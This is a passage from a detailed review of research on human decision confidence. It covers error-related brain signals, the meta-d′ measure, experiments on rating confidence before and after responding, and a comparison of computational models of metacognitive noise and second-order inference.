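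Decades before 2DSD, Rabbitt outlined the post-decisional model by comparing a decision to a committee that announces its result before all the votes are in. Later votes tend to favour the right answer, so an early mistake becomes apparent as the count continues. Two of Rabbitt's findings support this account. As *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes, people noticed fewer errors when the stimulus was very brief, which left them less information to keep processing. They also noticed fewer when another stimulus followed soon after the response, as expected if monitoring an old decision and making a new one use the same mechanism.

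Correcting an error differs from noticing it. A correction can follow an error within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and people sometimes make one even after being told not to. Reporting an error with a separate signal is slower and voluntary, is more impaired by distraction, and declines more with age. People even correct some errors without noticing them. A model in which an error report is simply a change of mind that has crossed a bound does not easily explain these differences. It needs a further step between the late evidence and the report, but that step could be as simple as comparing the evidence with a stricter cut-off, without any reasoning about how the choice came about.

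### Brain signals after an error

Researchers can follow some of this processing with electrodes on the scalp. In the flanker task, people see a row of letters such as SHS and identify the central one as fast as they can, ignoring the letters on either side. Under moderate time pressure, they get more than 20% of displays like this one, where the letters conflict, wrong. Within 100 milliseconds of an error, the voltage over the front and middle of the head dips. This dip, the error-related negativity (ERN), comes mainly from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. A slower positive wave, the error positivity (Pe), follows over the back of the head about 200 to 400 milliseconds after the error.

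*Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* lists three theories of what the ERN reflects: a mismatch between the intended and the actual response, conflict between competing responses, or a signal that things have gone worse than expected. Fleming and Daw interpret the speed of the ERN as a sign that evidence against the response builds up in parallel with the evidence that produced it. But a single stream of evidence could also produce the ERN this quickly, because evidence still being processed when someone decides can contradict the decision before the finger has finished moving.

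The ERN may also have more to do with correcting errors than with knowing about them. In one experiment, people had to look away from a target that suddenly appeared. They corrected all of their wrong eye movements but noticed only half of them. The ERN was equally large after noticed and unnoticed errors, while a clear Pe appeared only after the noticed ones. This difference between the ERN and the Pe is not settled, since *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* found that the ERN also tended to be larger for errors people were aware of.

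The Pe behaves much like a graded confidence signal. When experimenters paid people to report errors either more freely or more cautiously, their reports fitted a single scale from "surely right" to "surely wrong", with a cut-off that moved with the payments. The size of the Pe varied with these reports. Boldt and Yeung (2015) had people judge which of two displays contained more dots and then rate their confidence on a six-point scale. The Pe shrank steadily as confidence rose, whether or not the answer was right. Boldt and Yeung also trained a computer program to tell errors from correct responses using brain activity. The patterns it learned also predicted people's confidence in correct answers.

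Detecting an error and feeling unsure therefore seem to share a brain process, at least in part. The same process may also operate across the senses. *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks* found a Pe after errors in both a visual and an auditory task. In the auditory task, the Pe started later and lasted longer, and there was no prominent ERN.

Fleming and Daw's second-order model implies that error detection and confidence share a process, because knowing that one was wrong and being sure that one was right are two ends of one scale. The post-decisional model also implies this, and the brain recordings fit it well. Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, identified a brain signal that builds up to a threshold and triggers the choice. After the choice, the signal kept changing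 and represented the accumulated evidence that the choice had been wrong. It determined when and how accurately people reported their errors. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, argue that the Pe is this continuing accumulation.

Error detection thus excludes models in which one unchanging signal determines both the response and the confidence in it. It cannot distinguish post-decisional models from second-order models, because an error report does not show whether the observer also treats their own response as evidence.

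### When meta-d′ exceeds d′

A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ above 1 also seems to count against a plain readout, because it implies that the ratings are based on information that was not available for the choices. Fleming and Daw simulated observers with many combinations of noise in the decision and confidence variables, holding the correlation between the two at 0.5, and estimated meta-d′ for each. Ratios above 1 were common when the confidence variable was much less noisy than the decision variable. The same observers also detected many of their own errors, which makes sense because ratings separate errors from correct answers better when they can fall below "guessing" on errors.

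Maniscalco and Lau had suggested that such values come from estimation error or from criteria that shift between trials. Estimation error is large enough to produce them in individuals. Suppose the observer in the worked example, whose true d′ is 2, completes 200 trials. The estimate of d′ will be off by more than 0.2 about a third of the time. The estimate of meta-d′ will be even less certain, because it depends heavily on how the observer rated only about 32 errors. If the true ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is exactly 1, roughly half of such observers will have an estimated ratio above 1. A few high values in a group are therefore very weak evidence that anyone's true ratio exceeds 1, but random estimation error should not push the average of a large group well above 1.

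A shifting criterion can raise the meta-d′/d′ ratio above 1 even when the observer receives no late evidence. Suppose the cut-off between "left" and "right" drifts from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.5. The drift adds noise to the choice, so measured d′ falls from 2 to 1.79. If the confidence rating uses the original sample and the drift does not affect it, the evidence behind the rating still has a d′ of 2.

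Fleming and Daw reply that they see such ratios routinely. This answers the objection that the ratios arise by chance, but not the objection that they result from shifting criteria. To rule out shifting criteria, an experimenter has to vary the evidence available after the choice and show that the ratio changes with it. Even if shifting criteria explained every case, the ratios would still count against a strict readout model, because the drift makes the signal that determines the choice differ from the one that determines the rating. But they would not then be evidence of a second look at the stimulus, let alone of second-order inference.

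### Rating before and after answering

Testing whether people's own actions influence their confidence is more likely to distinguish the models. If a person's answer is evidence about the stimulus, giving it should change their confidence even when they have seen nothing more.

Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, tested 97 people, each on 30 anagrams of Polish nouns. Participants had 20 seconds to work on each anagram, then saw a word for about a third of a second and said whether it was the solution. Wrong words differed from the solution by only one or two letters. One group answered and then rated their confidence on a four-point scale. A second group saw the word, rated their confidence in the answer they were about to give, and then answered. A third group rated their confidence before seeing the word. The researchers excluded participants who scored below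 60% and one who always gave the same rating, and analysed the remaining 86.

Ratings predicted accuracy in every group, but best when people gave them after answering. Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.9 for people who had already answered, 1.5 for those who had seen the word but not answered, and 1.3 for those who had not seen it. People who rated after answering gave high ratings about as often as those who had only seen the word.

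Fleming and Daw came across these data after running their own simulations and regard them as confirming the model's prediction, but the confirmation is weak. The key comparison, between people who had seen the word and those who had also answered, gave a p-value of 0.046 in a one-sided test, or about 0.09 in the usual two-sided test. The analysis allowed for differences between people in overall accuracy but not in how closely their ratings followed accuracy, which tends to make a group difference look more certain than it is. People who rated last also had more time to think about the word. Siedlecka and colleagues thought that a model with a second stage of evidence accumulation fitted their results better than a direct translation of evidence into confidence.

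Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans (2020), in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, compared confidence ratings given before and after a response in the same people. Participants watched 600 red and green dots for 0.8 seconds and judged which colour was in the majority. After a blank second, a cue told them which key stood for which colour on that trial, so they couldn't prepare a key press in advance. They rated their confidence aloud from 1 to 4, either before the cue, between the cue and the key press, or after the key press.

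Wokke and colleagues measured metacognitive efficiency as meta-d′ minus d′, allowing the two bell curves to have unequal widths. Efficiency was higher when people rated their confidence after pressing the key than when they rated it before the cue. It was also higher for ratings just after the press than for ratings just before it, but this difference was not statistically reliable. The overall test across the three conditions gave a p-value of about 0.03, although the paper prints 0.0029. In a second experiment without the cue, efficiency was again higher after the press, and average confidence was slightly lower (2.63 versus 2.70). When the researchers combined the experiments, the data were about 19 times as likely if acting improves efficiency as if it does not.

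The selection of participants makes this figure hard to accept. Both experiments kept only people whose scores were between 0.5 and 2 in the condition where the rating came last, which left 15 of 25 in the first and 19 of 29 in the second. Nine of those removed from the second experiment had an average meta-d′ of about zero in that condition. Some may have had poor insight, and others may have scored low by chance. Removing people who scored low by chance in one condition raises its average compared with the others, even if the order of rating has no effect. A fairer rule would have selected people by their scores across all conditions or in a separate session.

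Wokke and colleagues controlled more carefully for thinking time. The blank second gave everyone time to finish processing the dots, and choices were no more accurate in one condition than in another. But people who rated last in a condition chose earlier and rated later, so we can tell little from the accuracy of their choices about whether the extra time helped their ratings. The researchers also point out that a memory of the dots probably fades, which should make later ratings worse. But Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian found that a delay can make confidence more or less accurate, depending on what people are judging.

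### Disturbing and removing the response

A more direct approach is to interfere with the brain's preparation of the movement. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) did this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs activity in the brain tissue beneath it. They targeted the premotor cortex, which helps to select movements. Each side of this region mainly prepares movements of the opposite hand, so they stimulated either the side that prepared the person's response or the side that would have prepared the other one. The pulse came 100 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared or immediately after the response.

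In the first experiment, 17 people judged which of two noisy patches contained a striped pattern. In the second, 18 people judged whether a pattern in the centre of the screen was horizontal or vertical, which made it unlikely that the pulse worked by drawing attention to one side. The pulse did not affect accuracy in either experiment, but it changed how well confidence separated correct answers from errors. With pulses before the response, average ratings on the four-point scale were as follows:

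| Experiment | Side of the brain stimulated | Correct answers | Errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Side of the chosen response | 2.63 | 1.89 | 0.74 |
| 1 | Side of the other response | 2.60 | 2.08 | 0.52 |
| 2 | Side of the chosen response | 2.88 | 1.93 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Side of the other response | 2.69 | 2.06 | 0.63 |

The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was also lower when the pulse hit the side of the brain associated with the other response. Pulses to the primary motor cortex, which sends the final commands to the muscles, had no such effect in another 17 people.

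This is the strongest evidence that activity related to a response contributes to confidence, because the experimenters caused the disturbance and the main result appeared twice. It counts against any model in which sensory evidence alone determines confidence. Pulses after the response may also have had an effect, which would count against models that fix confidence at the moment of choice. This is less certain because the fall in the ratio was clear only for early pulses, although the effect on ratings did not differ reliably between early and late ones.

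The result does not show that people were reasoning from their answer. The answer in the second-order formula is just "left" or "right", and people still know which key they pressed after a magnetic pulse. Fleming and colleagues consider whether the pulse added evidence for one of the responses. This would explain lower confidence after a pulse to the other side, but not why confidence in errors moved in the opposite direction. They also suggest that the mismatch made the ratings noisier, which would pull ratings of correct answers and errors closer together, as the table shows. A post-decisional model with noise between choice and rating could produce the same pattern.

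Smaller disturbances of the motor system also affect confidence, but not always as they would if people treated them as evidence for their choice. In *Revealing subthreshold motor contributions to perceptual confidence*, people were more confident when a muscle had twitched slightly before they responded, even if the twitch was in the hand they did not then use. If people read the twitch as a sign of the decision variable, a twitch in the wrong hand should have made them less confident. The researchers suggest that it may instead feel like a mistake caught in time. *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation-Induced Motor Cortex Activity Influences Visual Awareness Judgments* found that stimulating the primary motor cortex influenced how clearly people reported seeing something, and cites an earlier study in which key presses unrelated to the task raised such ratings whichever side they were on.

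Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020), in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, removed the response on half the trials. Their 23 participants watched red and green stripes alternate for five seconds and decided which colour had been on the screen longer in total. They then either reported the decision with a key press before rating their confidence, or only rated their confidence. They didn't know which kind of trial it was until the stripes had gone. Separately, on half of all trials, they held down a key for whichever colour was currently showing.

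Whether people reported their decision made no clear difference to their average confidence. Yet when they did report it, faster answers came with much higher confidence. Good evidence may therefore make people both fast and confident, without them using their speed to judge their confidence. Holding down keys during the display raised confidence but not accuracy, and had no detectable effect on metacognitive performance (the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was 1.06 with the keys and 0.98 without them).

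It is harder to tell from this experiment whether reporting the decision improves metacognitive performance, because participants did not report their decision on half the trials. For those trials, Filevich and colleagues assumed that participants had chosen the colour whose key they had held down longer. On trials with a report, this guess matched the reported decision only about 65% of the time. The ratio was 0.22 with a report and 0.25 without one, which shows no sign of a benefit, but errors in the guesses could have hidden a modest one.

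The finding of no effect on average confidence is more secure, but it doesn't necessarily count against Fleming and Daw's second-order model. The model predicts lower ratings after a choice than before it, though Fleming counts an unspoken decision as an action. If participants decided silently, as instructed, they had the same information on every trial, and the model predicts no difference. The same argument weakens the support from the two studies of rating order, which favour the model only on the assumption that people who rated first had not already decided silently.

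### The effort of a precise movement

Loretani, Bédé and colleagues (2026), in *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions*, varied how difficult a movement people had to make to give their answer. Earlier work by Sanchez and colleagues had found that people were more confident, but no more accurate, when answering required a more precise movement. However, people asked how sure they are might partly be rating how well they moved. So instead of asking for ratings, Loretani and colleagues offered another look at the stimulus after each answer, which people should want more when they are unsure.

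Twenty-four people saw a striped patch for a twentieth of a second and reported whether its stripes were vertical or horizontal by moving a mouse to one side and clicking inside a circle. The circle was large on some trials and about one-eighth as wide on others. Once the cursor had moved some way to one side, an invisible barrier stopped people from switching to the other.

After adjustment for movement time, people asked for another look on 53% of trials with large circles and 46% with small ones. Circle size had no reliable effect on overall accuracy, although accuracy was lower for small circles at one of the three screen positions. It also did not affect how long people took to commit to a side. The extra effort required by small circles came after that point, so it probably influenced confidence during or after the movement.

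Clicking in a small circle took about 0.3 seconds longer, which might have given people more time to process the stimulus. Loretani and colleagues reject this explanation because, for circles of a given size, slower movements went with more requests for another look. But people who are already unsure may move more slowly, which would produce this correlation whether or not extra time helps. A better reason to doubt the explanation is that small circles reduced requests without a clear difference between correct answers and errors, whereas more evidence should have reassured people mainly when they were right.

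In their standard forms, none of the three models predicts this effect. The size of a circle carries no information about the stripes, so an observer with accurate beliefs about their own reliability should ignore it. Loretani and colleagues suggest that people may feel more committed to an answer that took more effort, or may monitor a careful movement more closely. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was 1.13 for small circles and 0.76 for large ones, which hints at closer monitoring, but a second measure of metacognitive performance showed no reliable difference.

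They consider their findings compatible with Fleming and Daw's framework, and the findings can fit if people believe their careful responses are more reliable. In the worked example, an observer who has answered "right" with X_conf at 0 has a confidence of 0.69, which would rise to 0.74 if the observer believed that σ_act was 0.9 instead of 1. But the model does not imply that effort should change this belief. The finding fits a rule of thumb about effort at least as well.

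### What acting adds

These results would not establish second-order inference even if acting made ratings better at separating correct answers from errors without extra thinking time or motor cues. They would still not show that people use their answer as evidence.

The reason is that someone who rates confidence before choosing doesn't yet know which answer they will give. If X_conf and X_act differ, the answer may turn out to be the one that X_conf opposes. Once they have answered, they can check whether X_conf supports it. Consider an observer in the worked example, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two signals, who does only this and never uses the answer to learn about the dots:

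| How the observer forms confidence | When | Average on correct trials | Average on errors | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads X_conf alone | Before answering | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Reads X_conf alone | After answering | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Full second-order formula | Before answering | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Full second-order formula | After answering | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The gap in confidence between correct answers and errors widens more for the simple observer than for the one who uses the full formula. Average confidence also falls, as it did slightly in the second experiment by Wokke and colleagues. An increase in metacognitive sensitivity after acting would therefore rule out a plain readout, in which X_conf always supports the answer, and a post-decisional model without new evidence. It would not rule out a simple comparison between the answer and a separate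 or altered signal.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would ask people to estimate the probability that the dots had moved right, rather than rate their confidence in an answer. If they read the estimate directly from X_conf, it would be the same whether or not they had answered, because it doesn't involve judging an answer. They would have a reason to revise it after answering only if they treated their answer as evidence.

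Everyone would give the estimate at the same moment, say two seconds after the dots disappeared. One second earlier, on some trials, they would report the direction with a key press. On other trials a cue would tell them to press a key chosen at random, and they would report the direction only at the end. Both kinds of trial involve the same dots, the same delay and the same amount of movement. The experimenters would also vary how much precision the press required. The explanations then predict different results:

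| Explanation | Effect of reporting the direction instead of pressing a random key | Effect of a more demanding press |
|---|---|---|
| More time to process the dots | None, because the time is the same | None, if the time is still the same |
| Ease or effort as a cue to certainty | None, if the presses feel alike | Changes how extreme the estimates are, even after a random press |
| Comparing X_conf with the answer | None | None |
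| The answer as evidence | Estimates move towards the answer and become more accurate | None, if people's beliefs about their reliability are accurate |

The expected gain is small. With the settings of the worked example, the direction the observer considers more likely would be correct on 84% of trials without the answer and 86% with it. An experimenter would need about 4,500 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference from right and wrong guesses alone, though graded estimates would reduce the number. Siedlecka and colleagues had a total of 2,368 trials across three groups.

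People might also move their estimates towards their answer only because they like to be consistent. The experimenters could test this by giving participants false feedback on a similar task, leading some to believe that their choices were very reliable and others that they were poor. If people treat their answer as evidence, those who trust their choices should move their estimates further towards it, especially when the dots gave them little other evidence. A preference for consistency would not predict this difference between the groups.

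Silent decisions would remain a problem, because a person who has already decided gains nothing from pressing the key. If reporting the direction had no effect, the experimenters would need to know whether people had already decided before the random press. Recordings of the brain's preparation for a left or right response could help if each direction always had the same key.

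## Model fits, metacognitive noise and the case for two systems

Researchers can also fit many models to existing confidence ratings and see which fits best. Most of these models lie between the plain readout and the full second-order formula. People's ratings usually contain less information than their choices, and many of the models add something to the readout to explain the loss.

The same loss is a leading behavioural argument for a separate confidence system, but "separate" can mean several things. It can mean only that a further step, with its own noise, turns evidence into a rating. It can also mean that ratings use a signal that choices don't, or that they come from an inference about the choice. The first claim is the weakest and is compatible with a readout, because something in the brain has to convert evidence into a "3" on a four-point scale.

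### A noisy copy of the evidence

The simplest addition is a random disturbance between choice and rating:

X_conf = X_act + noise, where noise ~ N(0, σ_meta²)

Metacognitive noise is variability that affects ratings but not choices. If σ_meta is 1 in the worked example, the noise moves the copy to the opposite side of the criterion from the original sample on about 18% of trials. An observer who took the copy at face value would doubt the answers on all these trials, about 182 in 1,000, although 132 of them would be correct. Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), who compare 14 models in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, avoid this problem by giving all such trials the lowest rating.

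An observer who has only a noisy copy of the original sample and an unbiased criterion has no grounds for detecting an error, however sophisticated their reasoning. The copy contains no information about the dots that the original lacked, and the answer "right" shows that the original favoured right. The second-order formula therefore never puts confidence in "right" below 0.5, however far to the left the copy lands.

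If the observer compares a degraded copy of the evidence with fixed cut-offs, confidence is still a readout, though a noisy one. The noise could equally well be in the cut-offs, because comparing the sample plus noise with a cut-off of 1 gives the same result as comparing the sample alone with 1 minus the noise. A good fit therefore can't show whether the brain holds a second, degraded copy of the evidence or the person's cut-offs vary.

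In one variant, the signal decays to a proportion of its original strength before the noise is added. Decay alone need not change the ratings, because an observer could lower the cut-offs to match. When noise follows, halving the signal has the same effect as doubling the noise. With only one level of difficulty, the ratings therefore cannot distinguish decay from extra noise, and Shekhar and Rahnev could not recover the decay parameter from simulated data of this kind.

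Guggenmos (2022), in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, distinguishes noise in reading the evidence from noise in reporting confidence. The model converts the sample's distance from the criterion to a confidence scale from 0 (a guess) to 1 (certainty). On that scale, the worked example's confidence of 0.73 for a sample of 0.5 becomes 0.46. Noise that enters before the conversion changes confidence less when confidence is high, because the curve is flat there. For example, noise of −0.5 lowers confidence from 0.46 to 0 if the sample was 0.5, but only from 0.96 to 0.91 if it was 2. Noise that enters after the conversion does not necessarily shrink at high confidence.

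Guggenmos calls confidence in this model "second-order" because a later level assesses the evidence behind the choice. But it is a readout by Fleming and Daw's definition, because the calculation never treats the answer as evidence and the scale has no values for reporting an error.

The model also includes a multiplier on the evidence to account for people who are generally over- or underconfident. In the worked example, a multiplier of 2 raises confidence after a sample of 0.5 from 0.73 to 0.88. An observer who assumed half the true noise variance would also report 0.88. As Guggenmos acknowledges, the same fitted value can describe either a biased reading of the evidence or a mistaken belief about how noisy one's own senses are.

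### Unsteady standards and uncertain reliability

Shekhar and Rahnev had earlier proposed that metacognitive noise is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. In their model, the confidence cut-offs vary from trial to trial but never cross the criterion that separates "left" from "right". A cut-off's standard deviation is proportional to its average distance from that criterion, so the cut-off for the highest rating varies most. With a spread of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, a cut-off with an average distance of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.27, and one with an average distance of 2 has a standard deviation of 1.07.

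They attribute the noise to the cut-offs because people plausibly fail to hold a cut-off constant over thousands of trials. Noise in the signal would require a second representation of the evidence and an unknown source of noise acting on it. They therefore interpret the model as a direct readout with cut-offs that vary.

A model by Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris, called CASANDRE (confidence as a noisy decision reliability estimate), puts the uncertainty somewhere else. The observer divides the distance from the criterion by an estimate of their own sensory noise:

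confidence variable = |X_act|/σ̂

The estimate σ̂ varies from trial to trial around the true value. If the true value is 1, dividing a sample of 0.5 by σ̂ gives 0.5 when the estimate is correct, 1.0 when the observer underestimates their noise as 0.5, and 0.25 when they overestimate it as 2. This is still a readout in the sense that the observer doesn't use the answer to learn about the dots. But the observer has to estimate their own reliability, which a plain comparison with cut-offs doesn't require, so this model is closer to Fleming and Daw's than any other noisy readout is.

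Yet the two models can make the same predictions when there is only one level of difficulty. The ratio |X_act|/σ̂ exceeds a cut-off c exactly when |X_act| exceeds c × σ̂, and if σ̂ is lognormal, c × σ̂ is a lognormal cut-off. A person who is unsure of their own reliability will therefore give the same pattern of ratings as a person with unsteady standards. Shekhar and Rahnev found nearly identical scores for the two models in most participants when difficulty was constant.

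### Visibility and one-sided evidence

Rausch and colleagues proposed that people combine the evidence for their answer with an impression of how visible the stimulus is. This works like the visibility term in dynaViTE, but without the time course. The confidence variable is a weighted average of the sample and the amount by which the current stimulus is stronger or weaker than average, plus Gaussian noise. If visibility has a weight of 0.4, the average motion strength is 1 and the sample is 0.5, the confidence variable before noise is 0.7 on a trial with a strength of 2 and 0.1 on a trial with a strength of 0.5.

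This model is only partly a readout, because visibility affects the confidence rating without favouring either answer. It is still not an inference about the decision, since visibility is a property of the stimulus. But Shekhar and Rahnev think that in tasks where everything is easy to see and only the difference between the options is hard to judge, the visibility term may stand for people's running estimate of their own d′. If so, the same equation would describe knowledge about oneself. They also point out that the model assumes the observer knows the stimulus strength perfectly on every trial, which is unlikely.

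Positive-evidence models base confidence only on the signal for the chosen answer, like one of the rules in the experiment with two displays of striped patches. Suppose the signals for "right" and "left" are 1.2 and 0.9 on one trial, and 0.6 and 0.1 on another. The margin is wider on the second trial, but a person who neglects the evidence against their choice will be more confident on the first. Confidence in these models is a readout of part of the decision variable. A more flexible version gives the losing signal some weight, but less than it should.

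The idea would explain why people are more confident about intense stimuli even when experimenters add enough noise to keep accuracy the same. But Shekhar and Rahnev note that neural networks trained to use all the evidence also show this effect. They also found that the pure version always gives a meta-d′/d′ ratio of about 0.5, because it discards half the evidence, whereas people's ratios vary widely.

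### Three architectures

In 2016, Maniscalco and Lau compared three architectures. In single-channel models, the choice and the rating use the same signal. In dual-channel models, a "conscious" channel produces the answers people are sure of, and an "unconscious" one contributes to the rest. In hierarchical models, the rating is made at a later stage, based on a degraded version of the evidence behind the choice. They used data from metacontrast masking, in which a surrounding shape appears just after a target and makes it harder to see. With the right delays, people identify the target equally well in two conditions but report seeing it more clearly in one.

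The hierarchical models fitted best after adjustment for their complexity, and the best of them combined decay with Gaussian noise. This is reasonable evidence that information is lost between the choice and the rating, but not that ratings involve second-order inference, because "hierarchical" here means only that a later stage receives a worse signal. People were also rating how clearly they saw the target, which is a different judgement from how likely they were to be right. When Rausch and colleagues fitted a broader set of models to another masking task, the model that combined evidence and visibility fitted best.

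Shekhar and Rahnev note another drawback of masking, which is that nobody knows whether it changes the variability of the internal signals. A model may lose a comparison because it makes the wrong assumption about that variability rather than about confidence, so they chose simpler tasks.

### Fourteen models and three sets of data

Shekhar and Rahnev used existing data from three experiments. One group judged whether a grid contained more Xs or Os, another whether a striped patch tilted left or right, and a third whether a cloud of dots was moving to the left or right of vertical. Each model's score was lower, and therefore better, the more probable the model made people's actual responses, and higher for every free parameter. Difficulty was constant in the letter task, which makes two of the models equivalent to others, so only 12 were compared there.

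| | Letters | Tilted patches | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59 | 20 | 45 |
| Trials per person | 3,500 | 2,800 | 1,600 |
| Levels of difficulty | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| When people rated confidence | After answering | In the same click | In the same click |
| Best model | Lognormal noise | Lognormal noise | Positive evidence |
| Runner-up, and points behind | CASANDRE, 125 | Two correlated samples, 74 | Evidence and visibility, 268 |
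| Rank of the second-order model | 3rd of 12 | 13th of 14 | 12th of 14 |

The model with two correlated samples is the one Jang and colleagues developed for memory. The points are summed over all participants, so the 125-point difference between lognormal noise and CASANDRE is about two points per person. These two models correspond closely when difficulty is constant, so a gap that small probably reflects the fitting procedure more than participants' behavior.

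No model fit best in every experiment. The positive evidence model fit best for the dots but came close to last in the other experiments. This is probably because people's confidence in their errors rose with the strength of the motion, rather than falling as in the folded X, and few models can reproduce this. Tilted patches did produce the folded X. Shekhar and Rahnev suggest that people can easily see how scattered the dots are, but that the difficulty of the patches was hidden because overall contrast was constant. Only the model with a visibility term fit both patterns.

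They then combined lognormal noise with visibility in a new model. It ranked first for the dots, 215 points ahead of positive evidence, and a close second for the patches. This makes it the best current candidate for simple perceptual tasks. But they designed it after seeing where the other models had failed and tested it on the same data, so it still needs to be tested in a new experiment.

Many people's data could be modelled without any of these additions. Adding lognormal noise to a plain readout significantly improved the fit for 34 of the 59 people who judged letters, 11 of the 20 who judged patches and 22 of the 45 who judged dots. Adding late evidence improved the fit for only 4 people who judged letters and none who judged patches, but for 23 who judged dots. Even among the 12 people in the letter and patch groups whose meta-d′ exceeded their d′, late evidence didn't improve the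 fit for anyone.

### The second-order model's poor showing

Shekhar and Rahnev knew of no earlier study that had fitted the second-order model to real data. Its third place for the letters is less impressive than it looks, because when they estimated how common each model was among the participants, its share was no more than 1%, compared with 43% for lognormal noise. For the patches and dots, it was near the bottom on the total score as well.

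These results count against the model in the form tested, but they are weak evidence against second-order inference in general. The fitted version assumes that the observer knows how strong the stimulus is on every trial. Given a sample of 0.5, such an observer would have a confidence of 0.62 when the motion strength is 0.5 and 0.88 when it is 2. But people in these experiments saw the difficulty levels in random order and weren't told which was which. The Bayesian readout, which has no second stage, makes the same assumption and came last for both patches and dots. Both models even mispredicted how accurate people were. The most plausible cause is the strict calculation of the probability of being correct that both models use.

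The timing of the ratings also matters. People who judged patches and dots gave their answer and their confidence in one click, so they had no completed answer to use as evidence unless they had already decided silently. In the letter task, people answered before rating their confidence, and this was the only task where the second-order model ranked well by total score. Timing may not explain that result, because the letters also had only one level of difficulty, which removes the problem of known strength.

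Finally, none of the rating scales let people report that they had probably made a mistake. The scale for the patches ran from 50% to 100%, and the other two ran from low to high confidence. A second-order observer differs most visibly from a plain readout when its confidence falls below 50%, but these scales record all such confidence as the lowest rating.

Shekhar and Rahnev also tested whether they could recover each model's parameters by fitting the model to data simulated with known values. They could not reliably recover the second-order model's correlation, ρ, in any of the three designs. In the worked example, doubling σ_conf raises confidence at X_conf = 0 to 0.81, and removing the correlation raises it to 0.84. Either change makes the observer rely more on the answer, so different combinations of σ_conf and ρ can fit the data almost equally well.

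This is a problem for the theory, because ρ is supposed to measure how separate the signal behind confidence is from the signal behind the choice. A fitted value of 0.6 from such an experiment would be very weak evidence of how separate the two signals are in anyone's brain. But this problem doesn't explain the poor fits. In simulations, the second-order model was sometimes mistaken for 2DSD when difficulty was constant, but almost never for the winning models.

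### From noise to a second system

Some researchers have concluded that confidence ratings come from a different system than choices because ratings are noisier, and a single system should produce the same noise in both. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, object that the comparison is unfair. An observer choosing between "left" and "right" only needs to know which side of the criterion the sample is on, while choosing between "low" and "high" confidence requires judging whether the sample is far enough from it. This finer judgement might be noisier even if the same system makes both.

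A fair comparison needs first-order decisions that are as fine as the confidence judgements. Suppose a correct "left" earns three points and a correct "right" earns one. To maximise points, an observer should answer "right" only if its probability exceeds 75%, which in the worked example means a sample above 0.55. The same cut-off of 0.55 applies if both answers earn one point but leftward motion is three times as likely. An observer should also start to say "right, with high confidence" at this cut-off if high means above 75%. All three judgements require the observer to compare the evidence with the same point, but only the last is about confidence.

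Zheng and colleagues showed 319 online participants two squares for 0.3 seconds and asked them to choose the one with more dots (100 against 85). In one condition, participants then rated their confidence as low or high. In the other four, they gave no rating but saw a cue indicating that one side was worth three times as much or was three times as likely to be correct. The cue came before the squares in two of these conditions and after them in the other two. The researchers recoded the answers in the confidence condition to make them comparable with the rest. For one cut-off, they counted only "right, high confidence" as "right" and everything else as "left". For the other, they counted only "left, high confidence" as "left" and everything else as "right".

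Moving a fixed cut-off doesn't change d′, but a cut-off that varies from trial to trial lowers it. The average distance between the two shifted cut-offs and the average loss of d′ were approximately as follows:

| Condition | Distance between cut-offs | Loss of d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating | 1.72 | 0.38 |
| Likelihood cue before | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood cue after | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| Reward cue before | 0.70 | 0.16 |
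| Reward cue after | 0.87 | 0.11 |

Every condition showed a loss, so first-order decisions also become noisier when people have to judge the strength of the evidence. The loss was greatest for confidence, but the cut-offs also shifted most in that condition, and lognormal noise grows with that shift. When Zheng and colleagues accounted for this by fitting the lognormal model, they found no significant difference in noise between any two conditions.

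This undermines the inference from extra noise to a second system, because confidence ratings can be noisier than ordinary choices simply because they require a finer judgement. The evidence that the noise is equal is less firm. Each person did only 100 trials with confidence ratings and 150 with each kind of cue. The researchers could fit only people whose d′ was positive at all three cut-offs, which left 155 of the 288 who had passed the other checks in the confidence condition. That rule may have removed many of the noisiest people and made the conditions look more alike. The direct comparisons between confidence and the cues included between 68 and 89 people, enough to detect a moderate difference but not a small one.

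Equal noise would not show that there is only one system either. As Zheng and colleagues say, noise of the same size can have different sources, such as inattention to the cue in one case and a drifting standard in the other. There would be stronger evidence for a single system if the people with the noisiest confidence ratings also made the noisiest decisions after a cue. The researchers had planned to test such correlations using the loss of d′, but that measure was too unreliable with so few trials.

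### Blindsight, brain damage and inactivation

The other main argument for two systems comes from cases in which confidence does not match performance. In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex can guess the location or direction of things in the blind part of their visual field much better than chance, while insisting that they see nothing. Blindsight originally inspired dual-channel models, in which the unconscious channel survives the damage.

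A single signal can also produce much of this pattern. Suppose damage shrinks every sample in the worked example, noise included, to a quarter of its size. The sign of each sample stays the same, so the observer is still correct on 84% of trials. But if they still say "high" only when the distance exceeds 1, they will do so on about 1 in every 1,000 trials, down from 523. Zheng and colleagues note that many dissociations between confidence and accuracy have explanations of this sort. In Shekhar and Rahnev's comparison, which used people with normal vision, the dual-channel model did badly in all three experiments.

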